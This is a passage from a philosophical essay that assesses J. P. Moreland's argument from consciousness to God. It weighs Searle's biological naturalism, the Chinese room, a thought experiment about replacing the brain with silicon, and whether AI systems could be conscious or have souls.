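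Moreland also seems to apply a double standard. He wants naturalists to show that a mental state *must* arise from its physical base. Yet on his view God chose freely, so God could have created no one or matched experiences with brain states differently. He replies that personal explanation "follows its own inner logic". If so, an explanation can succeed without showing that its effect had to occur, and he needs a further reason for requiring scientists to show this. Physicists, for example, can explain why about half of a radioactive sample is left after a certain time without showing that any particular atom had to decay.

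The theistic and naturalist accounts are more alike than Moreland suggests. If God wills that pain accompany a certain pattern of neural firing, the pain must occur whenever the firing does, and the same is true if a law of nature links them. But both God's choice and the law could have been different. The theist's remaining advantage is that an agent can have reasons for a choice, whereas on the naturalist account no one chose the law for a reason.

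So the quality of the theistic explanation depends on God's reasons. Moreland says that persons are communal, love to share relationships, and want to bring other persons into being. This might give God a reason to create minds, but it does not explain why one pattern of neural firing is matched with pain and another with an itch, which is the question Searle could not answer.

### The argument as a comparison of odds

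Moreland also states the argument in terms of probability, which avoids the need to prove that the correlations have an explanation. Let T be theism, N naturalism, and C the existence of irreducible consciousness or its regular correlation with brain states. If T and N are the only options, then:

P(T|C) / P(N|C) = [P(T) / P(N)] × [P(C|T) / P(C|N)]

The left side gives the odds on theism given consciousness. These equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more probable consciousness is under theism than under naturalism. In the book, Moreland puts P(C|T) well above one half and P(C|N) close to zero, and concludes that the probability of theism given consciousness approaches 1.

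The following numbers are only illustrative. They start with odds of 1 to 99 for theism and set P(C|T) at 0.5.

| P(C\|N) | Odds after taking consciousness into account |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | about 50 to 1 for theism |
| 0.005 | about even |
| 0.1 | about 20 to 1 against theism |

The result depends on P(C|N), as Moreland recognises in his rejoinder. (On page 219 he once misprints this term, which his argument needs to be low, as P(C/T&k) instead of P(C/N&k), where k is background knowledge.) A low prior for theism does not by itself defeat his argument, but it can be too low for the evidence to overcome. Oppy puts the probability of theism near zero. If the prior odds were one to a million, the most favourable row of the table would raise the odds of theism only to about 1 to 200.

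### Is consciousness improbable if naturalism is true?

In the book, Moreland argued that naturalists have to treat consciousness as a brute fact, and that in doing so they concede that the probability of consciousness given naturalism, P(C|N), is very low. In a passage that Moreland quotes, Oppy replies that a fact is not improbable just because it is brute. If the existence of consciousness is a brute fact under naturalism, then consciousness and naturalism are independent, and P(C|N) is low only if consciousness is improbable whether or not naturalism is true.

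Oppy is right about the main point, that an unexplained fact need not be improbable. There may be no explanation of why a particular unstable atom decayed this morning, even though its decay was very likely. Moreland concedes the point and says that his wording was ambiguous. His view is that naturalism gives us positive reason to expect *no* irreducible consciousness.

Moreland had already considered a related objection, that P(C|N) is not low but unknowable. If we knew how all the matter was arranged in a universe with different laws, we might have no idea whether anything there was conscious. He gives four replies:

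- Treating consciousness as brute is ad hoc, given the theistic alternative.
- Naturalism itself favours entities that science can build up from physical parts.
- Laws govern changes in things that already exist, so nothing could make it likelier that consciousness would pop into existence than that a Toyota Camry would.
- It seems impossible that matter should produce consciousness by purely physical processes.

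The complaint about being ad hoc is a reason to prefer a rival theory, but it does not settle what naturalism leads us to expect. The complaint about consciousness popping into existence is mistaken, because physical laws govern the creation of new particles, and in any case Searle thinks of consciousness as a state the brain enters. The last complaint rests on an intuition that Searle does not share. Only the appeal to naturalism itself would make P(C|N), the probability of consciousness given naturalism, low, and whether it does depends on how strict naturalism has to be.

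We can put this in terms of the table, taking the existence of brains as given. Suppose that, before considering the evidence of consciousness, we assign a tenth of naturalism's probability to versions, including Searle's, on which such brains must be conscious. Then P(C|N) is at least 0.1, whatever the other versions imply. To bring it down to 0.0001, Moreland has to claim that all these versions together deserve no more than one ten-thousandth of naturalism's probability. He hasn't shown this, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

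Searle's laws make his theory more specific, which lowers its prior probability. Theists face the same problem. When Oppy remarks that many people have no interest in relationships or in bringing others into being, Moreland answers that the God of the Bible is loving and generous. Adding these traits raises P(C|T) but lowers the prior probability that such a God exists.

Page, in *Arguing to Theism from Consciousness*, tries to show that P(C|N), the probability of consciousness given naturalism, is low without assuming dualism. He begins with a weak version of the argument, in which theism and atheism start out equally probable. If consciousness has a probability of 0.75 on theism and 0.5 on atheism, the probability of theism rises only to 0.6. To strengthen the argument, he takes our laws of nature as given and asks how likely they were to lead to consciousness. He says we would have no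 moral qualms about running 100 billion random computer programs of modest length, so we must think it very unlikely that any of them would suffer. Evolution has produced only about five billion species, and it selects for fitness, not consciousness.

The comparison is imaginative but weak. Searle thinks that running a program is never enough for consciousness, so he could run the programs with a clear conscience and conclude nothing about brains. Page himself sees another difficulty. If our laws include one that links brain states to consciousness, consciousness may be certain on both theism and atheism. He suggests counting only laws about physical causes of physical effects. But this excludes the laws Searle believes in, and the original question was how likely those laws are if naturalism is true.

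Secular Frontier's *The Evidential Argument from Mind-Brain Dependence* argues that a more specific fact, that consciousness depends on the brain, is more likely if naturalism is true than if theism is. Theists who think God is a mind without a body already believe that minds can exist without brains. A theist can suggest reasons why God would embody human minds, but anyone who counts consciousness as evidence for theism should also count its dependence on the brain, which reduces the total support for theism.

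### A necessary link

Oppy also suggests that the link between brain states and experiences may be metaphysically necessary, meaning that it could not have been otherwise, even if we cannot see why. Step 5 would then leave out a possible explanation, one that is neither a scientific law nor anyone's choice.

Moreland replies that this would not explain why the brain states themselves came about. That is true, but steps 2 and 3 concern the correlations, and biologists can explain a good deal about how brains arose. Moreland also replies that, on a common-sense view, the link seems contingent, and that arguments for its necessity tend to presuppose physicalism. This second reply has some force against Oppy and more against Searle, who endorsed Kripke's argument that pain and neural firing could each occur without the other.

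Page has a better reply, that a necessary truth can still be improbable given what we know. Someone who has not checked whether a large number is prime can reasonably think it probably isn't, even if it is prime, and necessarily so. So a necessary link would damage the deductive argument but not automatically the comparison of odds, which would still depend on how strongly naturalists should have expected such a link.

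### What God adds

In *Consciousness, Theism and Naturalism*, Oppy objects that Moreland's theism requires belief in two kinds of reality, two kinds of causation, and two parts of each human being, and he does not see that this helps us understand consciousness any better. An earlier thought experiment, which Moreland reports, illustrates the objection. European explorers reach Australia, find that the inhabitants know advanced mathematics, and say they are not surprised, because God's mind already has such abilities.

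Moreland answers that the explorers need to explain how a particular culture developed its abilities, whereas he is explaining how there can be minds at all. He adds that God may be the best explanation of consciousness even if theism is worse than naturalism overall. The second answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument much more modest. The first does not remove the problem. "God is conscious, so it is no surprise that we are" explains as little about brains as the explorers' remark explains about Australia, so the explanation has to come from God's intentions.

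Oppy (2011), in *Moreland on Consciousness*, argues that at worst a naturalist has to accept consciousness and its connection with neural states as primitive. But Moreland also accepts God's consciousness, and its connection to the rest of God's nature, as primitive. Oppy concludes that the naturalist's worst case is no worse than theism, and that consciousness "cannot possibly favour theism".

This usefully corrects the idea that only naturalists are left with unexplained minds, but the conclusion is too strong. Two theories can have the same number of primitives and still give us different reasons to expect what we observe. If Searle needs a separate basic law for each kind of experience, a theist who can trace them all to one intention has a simpler account, but that simplicity helps only if the intention explains the details.

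### Why pain goes with injury

Recent work on what Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett call psychophysical harmony adds some detail missing from Moreland's account. According to their abstract, reproduced in Philosophy Stack Exchange's *Does psychophysical harmony strongly point toward theism?*, experiences go with physical states in "strikingly fortunate ways". For example, pain feels bad and accompanies behaviour that makes sense for someone who feels bad, such as pulling a hand out of a fire. People also say that they are in pain when they are. If the laws linking brains to experiences could have been different, the same movements and words might have gone with pleasure, or with no experience.

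Crummett tells Premier Unbelievable that a benevolent God might want us to be able to respond rationally to things. This would give God a reason to match injury with pain rather than pleasure, so it improves on Moreland's appeal to God's love of company. It still does not explain a good deal of suffering, such as chronic pain that the sufferer can do nothing to relieve.

The obvious naturalist reply, that evolution produced the harmony, assumes that pain makes animals withdraw and pleasure makes them stay. Animals that enjoyed being burned would then have died out. If pleasure had made animals withdraw, evolution would have favoured those that felt pleasure when burned. Searle might like the evolutionary reply, since he thinks consciousness helps animals survive, but he has to add the right connection between feeling and behaviour to his list of basic laws. A physicalist who identifies pain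 with a state that makes animals avoid injury doesn't have this problem, because nothing could then be pain without tending to have that effect.

In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid raises the further question of why the laws match the states of the universe so that there are any experiences at all. A law might link pain to an arrangement of matter that never occurs. Schmid finds that the candidate solutions borrow from solutions to other problems about harmony but face new challenges. So even if Searle accepts the laws as brute, he still has to explain why the universe contains brains to which they apply. Evolutionary biology may explain part of this, but it cannot explain why the laws concern the kind of brain that evolved.

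## Causal powers and conscious machines

If laws of nature link experiences to brain states, one can ask whether those laws apply only to brains. Searle is best known for denying that a computer could think just by running the right program, but he never denied that a machine could think. He holds both views because he believes thinking depends on causal powers that neurons have and programs lack.

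### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale University that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man's hamburger arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers infer that he did not eat the hamburger, though the story does not mention this, and Schank's program could also answer such questions. Enthusiasts concluded that the program literally understood the stories. Searle uses "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program thereby has a mind. He does not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

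Searle argues against strong AI by imagining himself alone in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols, which mean nothing to him, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more symbols. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, and he can identify the symbols by their shapes alone. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about stories, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

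A common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that no part of the system was outside him, and he still would not understand a word. Almond (2009), interviewing Searle for the website Machines Like Us, suggested that the man's head might then contain a second mind, which would answer "yes" if asked in Chinese whether it understood the language. Searle said that the second mind would have no way of attaching meanings to the symbols either. This assumes that following the program does not supply the meanings, which is what the two sides disagree about. Moreland's objections concern a different part of Searle's position, his view of what a thinking machine would need.

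### Simulation and duplication

Searle answers "obviously, yes" to the question of whether a machine could think, because human beings are machines and they think. He holds that an artefact with a nervous system enough like ours could think as well: "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." A different chemistry might also produce thought, so Martians might have minds even though their brains contain different stuff. He regards this as an empirical question, like whether anything without chlorophyll could photosynthesise.

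Searle argues that a machine can simulate the causes of mental states without duplicating them. He imagines a man turning valves in a vast network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes reproduce the order in which the neurons fire, but Searle denies that they understand Chinese, because they lack the neurons' power to produce mental states. Similarly, nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get them wet, and Searle told Almond that nobody would stuff a pizza into a computer running a perfect simulation of digestion.

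These examples are less decisive than they look, because a computer that simulates an accountant adding up a bill does add up the bill. We therefore need to know whether thinking is more like rain or more like addition. Searle replies that a pocket calculator adds only relative to the people who interpret it, since the calculator itself only undergoes a series of electrical changes. A person who consciously adds one and one is adding regardless of what anyone else thinks. If he is right about calculators, consciousness cannot consist in computation, because nobody's consciousness depends on an observer's interpretation.

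### The right causal powers

Searle says it is trivially true that anything able to produce a mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's. This is trivial only if "equal" powers are powers to produce a mind, since neurons also have powers, such as burning glucose, that a thinking machine might not need. On this reading, the claim that a machine with the right causal powers could be conscious is safe, but it does not help anyone identify such a machine. Similarly, a chemist who knew only that any drug with the right causal powers would cure malaria would not know which drugs to test.

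Searle's estimates of the prospects for conscious machines varied. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he allowed that, for all we know, someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. Two years later, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he thought it "empirically absurd" to suppose that we could duplicate the powers of neurons entirely in silicon. In 2009 he told Almond that we do not know how far the brain's mechanisms depend on a specific type of biological base. The 1990 and 2009 statements are easier to defend, because Searle did not know which features of neurons produce consciousness and so could not tell whether silicon could have them.

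Moreland's complaint that Searle has not explained consciousness makes a practical difference here. Searle told Almond that we should think about building an artificial brain as we do about building an artificial heart, which need not be made of muscle. But engineers know that a plastic pump can do a heart's work because they know that this work is moving blood and understand how a pump moves it. Similarly, anyone who understands liquidity can tell that mercury will be liquid if its atoms slide past one another, even though it is chemically nothing like water. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how neurons produce pain, so nobody can work out in advance which substitutes would also produce it.

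### Replacing a brain with silicon

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle describes a patient who is going blind because his brain is deteriorating. Surgeons plug silicon chips into his visual cortex, and his sight returns. As the deterioration spreads, they keep adding chips until no brain is left. Searle distinguishes three possible outcomes:

- The patient's thoughts, experiences and memories continue as before, and so does his behaviour.
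- His experience shrinks to nothing while his behaviour stays the same. During an eye test he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice, out of his control, reporting a red object.
- His mental life continues, but he gradually becomes paralysed. He hears the doctors say that he is obviously brain dead and that they might as well unplug the system.

Searle does not believe that silicon could preserve the patient's mind, but he thinks nobody can exclude any of these outcomes by reasoning alone. He concludes that behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. In another example, which he considers coherent, engineers give some factory robots a low level of consciousness because it helps the robots do delicate work. The robots are miserable, so the engineers design replacements that make the same discriminations without feeling anything.

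On Searle's view, a machine could pass every behavioural test without being conscious. This is reasonable if consciousness is a biological feature like digestion, but it makes it very hard to find out which machines have the right causal powers.

### Two laws that fit the same evidence

Suppose neuroscientists discover that people are in pain when, and only when, a certain pattern of signals, P, occurs in their brains. At least two laws would account for this:

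- *The pattern law:* a thing is in pain if and only if P occurs in it.
- *The neuron law:* a thing is in pain if and only if P occurs in it *in living neurons*.

Human brains consist of living neurons, so the two laws have the same implications for every human being, and no amount of data from human brains can support one law over the other. But if engineers built a silicon device in which P occurred, the device would be in pain according to the pattern law and not according to the neuron law.

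The laws conflict only because of the words "only if". If the neuron law were only that P in living neurons is enough for pain, it would follow from the pattern law, and both could be true. Searle's method of finding out which animals are conscious does not help us choose between the laws. He imagines that scientists discover a factor, *x*, that people, monkeys and dogs have and amoebae lack. Removing *x* from a person's brain causes unconsciousness, and restoring it brings consciousness back. If snakes also have *x*, we can infer that they are conscious, because the same causes have the same effects. But we cannot infer from this principle whether *x* is P or P in living neurons. Searle says that his method gives sufficient conditions for attributing mental states and that finding necessary ones would take a much richer theory.

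He might object that a pattern, like a computation, exists only relative to an observer. But the engineers could specify P physically, by stating which electrical changes cause which others and how quickly. Searle told Almond that tying computation to causation in this way stops people from interpreting any object as running any program they like. P would still leave out the chemistry of neurons, which matters under only one of the two laws.

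The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds a view closer to the neuron law. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he uses "biological naturalism" for the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Searle's theory has the same name but does not require a conscious thing to be alive.

If surgeons replaced the neurons in which P occurs with chips that pass on exactly the same signals, the patient's reports would not show which law was true. He would still say that he was in pain under either law, because his muscles would receive the same signals as before.

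Searle recommends imagining such cases from the patient's point of view, and in his story the patient notices that he is going blind. But Searle also believes that brain processes cause all our thoughts, and in this experiment the remaining neurons would receive the same signals as before, so they would not change in any way that could cause a new thought. Even if the pain had gone, the patient would sincerely believe that he still had it. Putting the neurons back would not reveal that the pain had gone, since he would remember having been in pain throughout.

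David Chalmers, who defends a version of the pattern law, treats cases like this as evidence for it because he finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience. Searle could reply that some people who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can still see, but those patients usually have other damage that might explain the mistake. Chalmers's argument gives the pattern law some support, but it relies on a judgement of plausibility rather than on a result the experiment could produce. A theory of why P goes with pain would be more useful, since it would show whether the chemistry of neurons contributes anything.

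### Thinking matter

Moreland's chapter on Searle does not discuss machines, and its criticisms do not rule out conscious ones. If Moreland is right, no physical account explains why neurons should produce pain, yet people do feel pain. So our inability to explain why silicon should produce pain is no reason to think it can't.

Moreland opens the book by quoting Leibniz, who imagined enlarging a machine that could think and feel until a visitor could walk around in it, as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain wouldn't find an explanation either, so the example does not favour brains over machines. Leibniz concluded that we should look for perception in simple substances, not in anything composite.

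The most relevant passage in the chapter on Searle is a reply to the atheist philosopher J. L. Mackie. John Locke had held that an omnipotent God could give suitably arranged matter the power of thought. Mackie asked how, if some material structures could be conscious, we can know *a priori* (independently of experience) that such structures could not produce consciousness by themselves.

Moreland replies that his own argument for God requires that God be able to add mental states to matter somehow. This does not imply that matter could produce them unaided, and Locke argued at length that it could not. Moreland adds that a naturalist is not entitled to claim that matter has a potential for consciousness. He cites David Papineau, who expects that future physics will not need mental categories.

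The point about Locke is correct. Someone who believes that God could turn water into wine need not believe that water might turn into wine by itself. The appeal to Papineau is weaker, because it concerns what Papineau would count as a naturalistic view of matter, not what matter can do.

In the same reply, Moreland says that, given theism, we cannot say *a priori* which mental states God will correlate with which physical states. If so, a theist cannot rule out *a priori* that God has chosen the pattern law. God might have a reason to prefer neurons, but the love of relationships Moreland appeals to does not provide one. Moreland's argument for God needs only property dualism, so it is compatible even with a machine that has conscious states but no soul.

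### Souls and computers

Moreland is a substance dualist, so to deny that a machine could be conscious, he would need the further premise that no machine will have a soul.

His interviews provide some material for such a premise. Swamidass (2020), in *J. P. Moreland*, announced a live discussion with him that would address whether artificial intelligence could ever have a mind, but the announcement does not include his answer. Mind Matters' *The Soul and Human Dignity* and *Consciousness and Free Will*, which summarise 2025 interviews, report his arguments for the soul but no view about AI.

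Moreland came closer to the subject of conscious machines on ThinkBiblically, a podcast from Biola's Talbot School of Theology, while discussing *The Substance of Consciousness* (2023), his book with Brandon Rickabaugh. He said that everything physical, including "a very complicated computer", behaves according to the laws of chemistry and physics, so a free choice requires more than a physical object. This implies that a computer without a soul could not choose freely, but it leaves open whether a computer could feel pain. Moreland also counts the brain as a physical object and thinks that people are free because they have souls as well as brains, so he would need another reason to deny that computers could have souls too.

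He might find one in Aristotle's distinction between substances and aggregates, which he uses to explain human nature, according to Mind Matters. A substance is a unified whole with its own nature, such as a dog, whereas an aggregate is a collection of parts. If only substances can have souls and every computer is an aggregate, no computer has a soul.

In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, Cutter argues that substance dualists should not be confident that no AI system will ever have a soul. He thinks that if humans have souls, and engineers eventually build AI systems that can do almost anything a person can and whose internal organisation broadly resembles a brain's, we should assign a probability above about 0.25 to some AI systems having souls. He would not go much higher, because much remains unsettled about what it takes to have a soul.

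His main argument is an analogy with aliens. They have language, art and governments, and their nervous systems process information roughly as ours do, but they are made of green goo that contains no carbon. If we have souls, few people would dismiss the possibility that these aliens have them too. The AI resembles us in the same ways and is also made of different materials. To dismiss the possibility that the AI has a soul, a dualist has to find something that a soul requires and that the aliens have but the AI lacks.

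Life is one candidate, but an AI might grow, reproduce and regulate itself. A natural origin is another, but if scientists assembled a human embryo molecule by molecule, it would very plausibly receive a soul. A third is being a substance. Our evidence that the aliens were substances would include their intelligent behaviour and the way their parts worked together towards goals, and an AI might provide the same evidence.

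Cutter does not claim that engineers would create these souls. He quotes Alan Turing's suggestion that people who build thinking machines would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates", and would no more usurp God's power than parents do.

The analogy is effective against a dualist who readily grants souls to aliens but refuses them to machines, though it is less effective as positive evidence that machines have souls. If aliens who had never met us talked about their feelings, the best explanation might be that they had feelings. A computer trained on human writing could talk about feelings whether or not it had any. Such training need not prevent the computer from having a soul, but it weakens the evidence for one. Searle made a similar point in 1980, saying that we would attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like a person until we learned that a program accounted for its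 behaviour.

Cutter also mentions the possibility that physical causes account for everything that happens in the computer but not for everything that happens in the alien's body. Moreland could use this difference, because he thinks that human souls act on human brains. But on Cutter's account, a physical system can have a soul that it affects but that does not affect it. A computer's soul might then feel pain while the computer's circuits worked exactly as the engineers had designed them to.

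Examining the circuits would not reveal whether such a soul existed. Moreland makes a similar point about brains. According to Mind Matters, he told more than a hundred neuroscientists at the National Institutes of Health that their data fit physicalism, property dualism and substance dualism equally well. If neuroscientists cannot show whether people have souls, computer engineers are unlikely to show that machines lack them.
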